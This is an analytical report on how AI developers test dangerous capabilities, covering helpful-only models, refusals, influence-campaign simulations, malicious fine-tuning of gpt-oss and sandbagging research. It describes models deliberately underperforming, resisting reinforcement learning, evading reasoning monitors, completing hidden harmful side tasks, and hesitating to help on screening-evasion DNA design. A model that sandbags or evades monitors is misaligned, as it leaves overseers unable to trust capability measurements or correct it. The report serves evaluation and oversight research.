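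The ordinary Mythos 5.1 did very well on short, well-defined tasks. Most of the evidence for placing Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold came from people working with the helpful-only version. They reported that it rarely had new ideas, extended weak plans instead of challenging them, and presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the ordinary one. It says similar weaknesses are "readily observed" in the ordinary version and that the difference only modestly reduces its confidence.

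That is the closest Anthropic comes to comparing the two versions in biology, and it gives no figures. The omission matters because Anthropic cites these weaknesses as evidence that the model can't do certain things. If the tested version is worse at science than the released one, that evidence makes the released model look safer than it is.

Anthropic could have measured the difference without asking the ordinary model to help with weapons. In one of its exercises for Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Because the task was protective, an ordinary model would probably have refused much less than in the weapons exercises. If some teams had used the final model and others the helpful-only snapshot, the graders' scores would have given a rough estimate of the difference. Five teams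 would be too few for a precise estimate, particularly as the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'.

OpenAI gave more information about refusals for GPT-6 Astra. It published two scores on the 60 questions about laboratory knowledge, one that counted refusals as correct and one that didn't. The two scores differ by 16 questions, so the ordinary model refused more than a quarter of the test. Anthropic's "small fraction" of refusals describes a helpful-only version, so the two refusal rates are not directly comparable, but a similar pair of scores from Anthropic would let readers check how small the fraction was.

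### Cybersecurity tests with the classifiers off

For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 through the API "with safeguards off", meaning that the classifiers were off but the refusal training was still in place.

The refusal training has a large effect on openly malicious requests. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 its coding tools and 61 prompts it should refuse, such as requests to write malware, and ran each prompt ten times without the extra safeguards. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also completed 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate or ambiguous tasks, such as testing a website for weaknesses.

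A capability test can therefore give very different results depending on how its tasks sound. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write an exploit. Software awards up to 16 flags based on how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt, which it could not have done if it had refused most of the tasks. Refusals can't have distorted this result as much as they would on the malware prompts, but they could still have lowered the score. Anthropic also ran a variant in which the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This should recover some of the flags lost when a model gives up, though it might not change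 a firm refusal.

Anthropic says that these results show the underlying model's capability and reflect what vetted cybersecurity customers can get. The second claim is better supported, because those customers' model, like the tested model, will have refusal training. The results give only a lower bound on what a thief could do with the model after training the refusals away.

Anthropic does compare the tested model with the general product here, though by reasoning instead of separate scores. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers on most interfaces. The classifiers fired consistently across all cybersecurity capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 and reports no results for Fable 5.1. This is reasonable for a user who doesn't try to hide what they are doing, but the Mythos 5.1 scores are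 the relevant ones for someone who can get past the classifiers.

OpenAI's threshold for the most serious cyber risk shows why it matters so much in cybersecurity which version of a model is tested. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both conditions are about what a model can do, so a refusal would not be evidence that the model was below the threshold.

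### The influence-campaign result

Anthropic's clearest use of a helpful-only model was in a test of political manipulation. Its framework has two tiers for this risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Tier 2 also requires skills such as building relationships, exploiting trust and changing people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

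For the test, Anthropic built a simulation of several social media platforms. The model could create or acquire accounts, post, and track how its posts performed over a campaign of several weeks. The simulation banned some accounts and limited how fast the model could act, as real platforms do. The model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario, and find and inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

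| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, although the company does not say with the results where that range begins. Anthropic still called the finding inconclusive because the model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets of the campaign, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or change their minds.

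The use of simulated people is a good reason for doubt, because Tier 2 depends partly on effects that only human subjects can show. The near-perfect score is a weaker reason. It explains why Anthropic cannot say how far the model's ability extends, but it is not evidence that the model falls short of Tier 2. Together, the two reasons mean that Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached Tier 2.

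Anthropic handled a similar uncertainty differently in biology. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it and applies the corresponding protections. For manipulation, it left the question open while it improved its safeguards and developed a more realistic test. The difference may be justified, since a biological weapon could do far more damage than a social media campaign. But a reader who sees only that Anthropic has not declared Tier 2 reached could easily take that as a finding of safety.

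The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario, but it is not clear which helpful-only version was tested. Anthropic says at the start of its section on malicious use that every evaluation there used the final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. This contradicts its account of the influence test, and the biology section has the same contradiction. Anthropic also describes the helpful-only version inconsistently, as having no safeguards at all in the introduction, harmlessness safeguards "removed" in the biology section, and "reduced harmlessness training" in the account of the influence test.

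A version with reduced training might still refuse some steps of a campaign. Refusals could hardly have lowered the score of Mythos 5.1, which got 29.5 points out of 32, but they might explain some of the points Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic also does not say whether the biology and influence tests used the same helpful-only weights, so what it reports about refusals in biology may not apply to the influence test.

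### When a model's name is not enough

Even the product names can be misleading, because Anthropic uses them inconsistently. In the introduction, the distinction between "Fable 5.1" and "Mythos 5.1" concerns classifiers. In parts of the section on agents, Anthropic treats the names as interchangeable. Where it does distinguish them there, "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation), and "Fable 5.1" means the model on Anthropic's website with a nearly final version of the product's instructions.

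Fable 5.1's scores on prompt injection tests, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read, may partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic wanted to measure what customers would experience, so it let Opus 4.8 answer whenever a classifier redirected a request. It also now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on. An outside result for Fable 5.1 and an in-house cybersecurity result for Mythos 5.1 can therefore describe quite different systems, even though the two models have identical weights.

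Developers also correct their cards after publishing them. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had run the earlier evaluations with the wrong configuration. Anthropic corrected the description of a computer-aided design test in its Mythos 5 card, which had described a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the tests. Both tests measured useful skills rather than dangerous ones, but the corrections show that a developer's account of its method can differ from what it actually ran. Because cards can change, a citation of a score needs the card's date as well as the model's version.

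When other people report the results, they can leave out which version was tested. In November 2026, Anthropic again released one model in two forms, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards in Fable, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes several of the biology findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The quoted passages refer only to "Claude Mythos 5.2". In the previous card, Anthropic used the equivalent name for sessions that mostly involved a helpful-only snapshot, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which version the teams had.

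Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have led the company to decide otherwise. Knowing which version of the model produced a score would not answer that question unless Anthropic had also said, before the test, what score from that version would count as crossing the threshold.

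## Does a helpful-only version show everything the model can do?

Even when a developer says exactly which version it tested, a helpful-only score can understate the released model's ability. The version may still refuse some tasks, or do them badly with no sign of this in its output. If it comes from an earlier snapshot, it lacks whatever the model learned afterwards. The training that removed its refusals may also have made it less capable.

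Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 is the best example of these problems. It reports a fairly detailed check for refusals and underperformance, but gives no measurement of how much the older snapshot or the extra training reduced the model's measured capabilities.

### Open refusals and silent failures

Suppose a helpful-only version gets 100 tasks, solves 76, openly refuses 5 and fails the other 19. If the 19 failures were its best attempts, it could have scored between 76 and 81, depending on how many of the refused tasks it would have solved. The developer can ignore the refusals if its capability threshold corresponds to a score of 85, but if the threshold is at 80, it has to find out what the model could have done on those five tasks.

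OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include intervals of this kind, although they come from the ordinary model. On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores were below the benchmark of 54%, so the refusals did not affect the outcome. They did not affect it on 156 questions about unpublished protocols either, because Astra's unadjusted score of 48.44% was already above the benchmark of 36.4%. Refusals leave the outcome in doubt only when the benchmark falls inside the interval, as it did on the 60 laboratory-knowledge questions.

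If the model may be silently underperforming, its score of 76 is still a valid minimum, but the test no longer gives a useful maximum. An evaluator can't tell which of the 19 failed tasks were too hard and which the model could have solved. If it could have solved all of them, and the five it refused, it could have scored 100.

A model can silently underperform without anything like a motive. On one of the two long virology tasks, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable and below two older models, Mythos Preview (0.81) and Opus 4.7 (0.82). It fell short partly because of how it wrote its answers. Anthropic found that they were typically shorter than those of Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earned marks. The company doesn't think the model had become less capable, which is plausible, since it scored 0.91 on the other task.

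### Hesitation in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). To look for this behaviour, Anthropic sampled 2,440 test transcripts. The helpful-only version's automated tests on known biological weapons supplied 1,700 of them, and the rest came from the ordinary model's tests in cybersecurity and AI research. Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and separately scored it for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then checked every transcript that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

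Only nine transcripts met either condition. In one, a model decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its result on a programming test. The other eight came from the helpful-only version. In six, the model considered in its written reasoning whether to refuse and concluded that it should make a proper effort. In the remaining two, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening, and wrote that it should not try too hard to do so. Anthropic is not sure these two answers were worse than usual, because designs that evade screening better tend to assemble less well, and models make the same compromise for purely practical reasons. Anthropic still calls the stated motive concerning, because the helpful-only version might hold back in other circumstances.

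Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%, but hesitation could have been much more common in the DNA test if that test supplied only a small part of the sample. Anthropic does not say how many of the 1,700 came from each test.

In another transcript, the helpful-only version recognized that its task looked like a biosecurity evaluation and gave this as one reason for helping. This seems to have made it more cooperative, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will hold back when it recognizes a test.

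Anthropic gives three reasons why hesitation did not significantly affect its conclusions. The first is that, in the cases it saw, the model went on to do the task without materially worse results. A separate behavioural audit supports this. In about 1,450 simulated investigations of each version, the helpful-only version, like Mythos 5, very rarely took misaligned actions on its own initiative. One of the largest changes was that it would say an AI should not cooperate with misuse and then cooperate anyway. But the audit did not measure scientific skill, so it can't show whether the model's help was as good as it could have been.

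Anthropic's second reason is that the helpful-only version readily points out the limitations of its work, so experts would notice any hesitation and get past it. This is convincing for red teaming, where a person reads the answer and can ask for a better one, but less so for the automated tests, where a grader marks whatever the model submits.

The third reason is that several of the most important tests involved harmless tasks, such as defending crops against a fungus, which gave the model no cause to hesitate. Anthropic ran these tests on the final, ordinary Mythos 5, and they produced some of its strongest evidence that the model was close to CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons. But Anthropic's evidence that the model fell short was its weak ideas and poor judgement, which experts observed partly in weapons exercises with the helpful-only version. Hesitation could therefore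 have distorted some of that evidence.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the review on 800 transcripts, 500 of them from the helpful-only version. None scored above 1 for sandbagging. One helpful-only transcript scored above 2 for strangeness because the answer broke down into gibberish, which Anthropic did not consider deliberate. Yet Anthropic also reports in the same card that this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Both statements could be true if the refusals happened in other tests or the grader did not count open refusals as sandbagging. Anthropic doesn't explain which, and it refers readers to the card for Mythos 5, a different model, for a discussion of the problem.

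### The missing comparison

In a footnote to the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says it "did not directly compare performance" between the helpful-only version and the final model, though it expects their dangerous capabilities to have been "broadly similar". That may well be right, but the two versions differed in age and training, and either difference could have lowered the helpful-only scores.

Giving both versions the same harmless biology tasks would have measured only the combined effect. To separate the two causes, Anthropic could also have tested the ordinary snapshot from which it made the helpful-only version. Comparing that snapshot with the helpful-only version would have shown how much removing the refusals had weakened the model, and comparing it with the final model would have shown what the later training had added.

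OpenAI published something closer to this comparison for GPT-6 Astra. It gave both versions several biological prediction tests based on mostly unpublished laboratory data.

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the function of a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
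| Which mutations will appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Which of five designed proteins binds to its target (higher is better) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on one, and both versions scored zero on the last. The differences are small compared with how far both versions were from each benchmark, so OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion with either one. The results suggest that removing refusals did not seriously damage Astra's ability to make predictions from data. They don't rule out a smaller loss, since the helpful-only version scored an eighth lower on the protein test. They also show little about how well the model would advise someone over a long project.

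Experts found weaknesses in the advice Mythos 5.1 gave. For example, it reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Anthropic thinks some of these weaknesses may have been worse in the helpful-only version and is working on remedies.

One possible explanation is that training a model to go along with harmful requests also makes it go along with bad plans. Some findings about Mythos 5 fit this. Anthropic's external red team found that the model often noticed scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway, much as the helpful-only version in the audit objected to misuse and then helped. Anthropic does not make this connection, and without a direct comparison it is only a guess. If this is correct, the training that makes a helpful-only version useful for testing also makes it a worse scientific adviser than the released model.

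### Searching for sandbagging

Sandbagging is harder to study than hesitation because a model that deliberately underperforms may leave no sign of it. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes three ways Anthropic looked for sandbagging.

It first drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them, and a researcher checked every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a concerning-behaviour score of at least 3 out of 10. They found no explicit sandbagging.

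The company then looked for tasks on which the model had become worse during training, which could mean it had learned to hide an ability. On eight of about 200 tasks, a later snapshot scored clearly lower than an earlier one. Three of these tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The later snapshots had begun to refuse them, while the helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly. Three other drops also had ordinary explanations, such as every snapshot already doing well on the test. The last two were on weapons-related tasks that the model almost never refused. After a brief investigation, Anthropic attributed these two drops to harmless variation in behaviour, but said it did not yet clearly understand them.

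Finally, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the model that the company associates with refusing and with recognizing a test. If the model had been holding back on biology questions for either reason, its scores should have risen, but they didn't. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But the questions came from a public test of practical biology rather than from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests.

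Reviewers who find no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts may have missed some. If they would have recognized every case, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. If they would have recognized only one case in ten, the limit rises to 3%. Nobody knows the real detection rate when transcripts don't state the model's intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by its method, but it thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing this in their reasoning.

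OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra make that assumption less safe. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, the model could usually evade the systems meant to catch it, including one that read its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade them. They therefore show that Astra can hide underperformance, but they are not evidence that it does so without being told to.

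### Can more training recover what a model withholds?

Developers who can't reliably detect sandbagging might still be able to remove it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and removal in a contest between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, without training any of them. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging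 models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. The blue team read its transcripts, with help from automated tools, and found nothing suspicious. Developers who rely on reviewing transcripts could miss sandbagging in the same way, though Cedar was an unusually hard case because the red team had trained it to escape notice. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might discuss the plan in its reasoning and be easier to catch.

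Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. The blue team took one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and trained each suspected model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above what it achieved with the password. After the contest, the same method raised the score of Oak, the other sandbagging model, by about 35 percentage points on the hacking test where it had been underperforming. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training had probably also taught it something new. One of the models that was not sandbagging gained 10 points on a science test, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging.

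Taylor and colleagues also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests, much as developers do when they make a helpful-only version from a finished model. This training recovered none of the hidden ability. They warn that such training could even cause sandbagging by accident, if it penalizes only open refusals and the model learns to underperform without refusing. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with no visible refusals is performing as well as it can.

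The successful method needs a correct solution to the kind of task the model is underperforming on. For a new weapon, there may be no such solution, or nobody may want to write one. Training on solutions to other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but it was not effective against selective sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their models, which both came from the same Llama model, may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags to pursue its own goals.

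Reinforcement learning doesn't require written solutions, but it works only if the model tries to succeed. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, scoring 1 against an average of 0.125, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A model could therefore keep an ability hidden by never using it during training.

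Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can resist reinforcement learning meant to recover lost performance. They trained models to follow particular strategies for underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks. The models kept underperforming on these tasks during reinforcement learning, while still doing well on related ones. Reinforcement learning had mostly worked in 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, but those models had only learned to imitate a weaker model and did not reason about a strategy. Supervised training on worked examples quickly restored the ability in the newer models too.

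Jang and colleagues had to build this resistance into their models, and fairly simple monitoring could detect it. They also found that current leading models can reason explicitly about avoiding successful attempts when they know enough about their training, though the models were much less inclined to act on that reasoning. Failing to recover an ability with reinforcement learning alone does not show that the ability is absent, which is a reason for developers to include worked examples when they try to recover one.

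### How close is the score to the ceiling?

A helpful-only score is arguably close to the most a model can do. Anthropic has found very little hesitation in its helpful-only versions, and OpenAI's two versions of Astra performed about equally well. The models that hid their abilities in these experiments did so because researchers had trained or told them to. A developer that assumed without evidence that every model had large hidden abilities could never conclude that any model was safe.

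That case is strongest for short tasks with clear answers. On longer tasks, better prompting can still improve results considerably. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to complete a harmful side task during each of several long tasks, without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. It almost never succeeded with the standard prompt, but it succeeded 9.2% of the time with a prompt improved by an automated search. Anthropic also expects that better prompts and tools could reduce two of the weaknesses its weapons testers reported: invented citations and a tendency to lose track of requirements in long sessions. OpenAI describes its evaluations of Astra as a lower bound for similar reasons.

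Understating a model's abilities matters more when the model is close to a threshold. Astra's helpful-only scores were so far below OpenAI's benchmarks that a small loss of skill would not have changed the outcome. But Anthropic considered Mythos 5 near the border of CB-2 and called its judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, so even a modest understatement could lead to the wrong classification. In such cases, the developer needs a stronger method than removing refusals, such as training the model further on the dangerous domain.

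## What does fine-tuning for dangerous tasks add, and what did it show for gpt-oss?

Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to attempt dangerous tasks, and training it on those tasks can also make it better at them. Many attackers could remove refusals, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Fewer could train a model on dangerous tasks, because that takes suitable data, expertise and more computing power, but those who succeeded might end up with a more dangerous model than the helpful-only version the developer tested.

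In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the effect of removing safeguards alone. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of very different sizes on dangerous biochemical and cyber tasks, before and after removing the safeguards, and found that the gap between the two scores widened as the models got larger. Removing the safeguards need not have taught the larger models anything, since they probably already had more dangerous abilities that their refusals had hidden.

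A developer of open-weight models must also consider the abilities that fine-tuning could add, because it can't correct an underestimate after release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access once it has released a model's weights. Before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to modify the larger one as a capable attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published account of such an attempt and introduces the term "malicious fine-tuning". It points out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of how a retrained version would behave.

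### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect dangerous data, and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and started from a nearly finished snapshot of the model.

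OpenAI first trained away gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The resulting version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability, as measured by GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI makes the same kind of helpful-only version of its closed models.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it problems to practise on. Some of the problems involved finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts.

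The researchers trained a separate version of gpt-oss for cybersecurity on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant attacks deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI's safety framework also covers AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss specifically for this, because they thought the model was far from the High threshold and that a little more training would not bring it much closer.

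### What each step added in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own. One requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, which a model grades against a detailed rubric. The other three cover hands-on laboratory knowledge and errors in published and unpublished protocols, as in OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The table gives scores in percent. The o3 row shows results for a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model with web browsing, which the researchers used to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking o3. The other companies' open-weight models had no browser and no extra training, so the researchers used jailbreaks when those models refused.

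| Model | Threat questions | Hands-on knowledge | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, ordinary | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss, with biology training as well | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
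| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Expert benchmark | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

On the threat questions, removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of the final 71.5 points. Most of this gain came from willingness to answer, because the ordinary model refused every question and scored zero. The other three tests use harmless-looking questions that the ordinary model rarely refused, and removing refusals changed those scores little. The largest change was a four-point drop on published protocols, which is about four of the 108 questions and could easily be chance.

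Browsing helped most with hands-on knowledge, where it added 8.4 points. A browser doesn't change the model's willingness or what it has learned, and an attacker could connect one without training the model.

The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points on each test. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the browser. They had not expected a dramatic change from the training, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, but they also say their training data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. The results don't show which of these limited the gain more. If it was the earlier reinforcement learning, attackers would gain little from more training, but if it was the data, better data might help them considerably.

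The researchers also looked for effects of OpenAI's data filtering, which had removed some hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might gain little in the short term by putting biology data back. The evidence for this is weak, since the two models differ in other ways and nobody tried restoring the data. The researchers list restoring it among the methods that might have produced a stronger model.

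### How close it came to o3

The abstract describes the fine-tuned model as weaker than o3. On OpenAI's own tests, it was clearly weaker at troubleshooting protocols but scored almost the same as o3 on the other two tests. The paper's text puts it one point ahead of o3 on hands-on knowledge, but the plotted scores and the model card put o3 ahead.

The fine-tuned model and the helpful-only o3 scored closer together on SecureBio's tests. The fine-tuned model scored higher on knowledge of human pathogens (53.6% to 49.0%) and molecular biology (48.8% to 47.5%), but lower on questions that require rare expertise (47.9% to 54.8%). The average difference across the three tests is less than half a percentage point, so Wallace and colleagues describe the two models as similar. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model by hand and gave it longer design tasks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the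 model less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

To compare gpt-oss with an open-weight model that could browse, the researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, which appears to run on DeepSeek R1. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three to five points higher on the same three tests but lower on virology, with 36.4% against 44.8%. The version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed had scored 42.2% on virology, so browsing and biology training together may have made the model slightly worse at it, though the drop could also be noise because the test had 101 questions.

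### Little gain in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity training had less effect. On professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training, the model's score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. After training, it scored three points below o3. A model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in twelve attempts.

The steps that had helped in biology helped little here. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. About browsing, 74% of the time the trained version didn't try to use its browser, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model worked poorly as an agent. For example, it managed time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

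Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, including training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated how many challenges an attacker could solve by trying repeatedly. Their formula for the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α), where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, α would equal 1. A smaller α means that later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures and add less. Fitting this curve to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

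OpenAI also tested whether the models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks. Every model scored zero without help, so none was ready to run such an attack alone. The test gave no credit for partial progress, so the scores can't show whether training had brought gpt-oss any closer.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. It concluded that the larger gpt-oss model stayed below the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it with what the company calls its "field-leading training stack".

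The protocol tests are the best support for the biological part of this conclusion. The fine-tuned model scored about half the expert benchmark on published protocols and more than ten points below it on unpublished ones. But it was only about four points short on hands-on knowledge, and it scored more than three times the expert estimate on the threat questions. OpenAI has not published its criteria for High, as METR (2025) noted after reviewing the method, so readers can't tell how the company weighed these results. The conclusion also covers chemical weapons, although all the evaluations OpenAI lists for this category are biological.

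### Comparing a new model with those already public

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. If another public model is just as capable, withholding gpt-oss would do little to protect people. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have few ways to intervene after release.

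*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version says the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

The scores support this better on some tests than on others. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking both scored a little higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the threat questions, and Kimi K2 came within about a point of it on hands-on knowledge. But on troubleshooting unpublished protocols, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% and its best open competitor 18.4%, and even the ordinary gpt-oss was significantly ahead. A lead in troubleshooting matters more than a lead in textbook knowledge, because troubleshooting was the main weakness keeping these models below expert level.

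The comparison was also uneven, because only gpt-oss had a browser and extra training. The same treatment would probably have improved the other models, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious. But test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run and retrain. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so it could be useful to attackers who can't run a bigger model with similar scores.

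A more basic problem is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a score of 60 marks a dangerous level and the best public model scores 40. If each new release beats the previous best by four points, the fifth reaches 60, and every developer can truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Comparing a model with those already public is useful as a second test, but it can't justify releasing a model that is dangerous in absolute terms.

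### From OpenAI's best attempt to an attacker's

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace, the paper's first author, described the goal as estimating "a rough 'upper bound'" on the harm attackers could do. The model card says the capture-the-flag results are probably "lower bounds" on the model's capability. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI probably did better than most attackers could have in 2025 but may not have found the best that anyone could do. But OpenAI needs the upper bound to conclude that attackers will not reach High.

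The best argument for an upper bound is OpenAI's expertise. Few attackers have comparable training methods, and assembling some of the biology data took more knowledge than a novice is likely to have. But a million-dollar budget is small for a government or a large company, and METR notes that actors with more resources were outside the scope of its review. If even one of them succeeded and published the resulting model, a novice could download it.

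OpenAI's choice of tasks also limits what we can conclude from the scores. Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, and the published results include no trial of whether novices got further with the fine-tuned model than without it. The cybersecurity training contained many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI has said that its biology assessments in general rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and can't definitively predict misuse.

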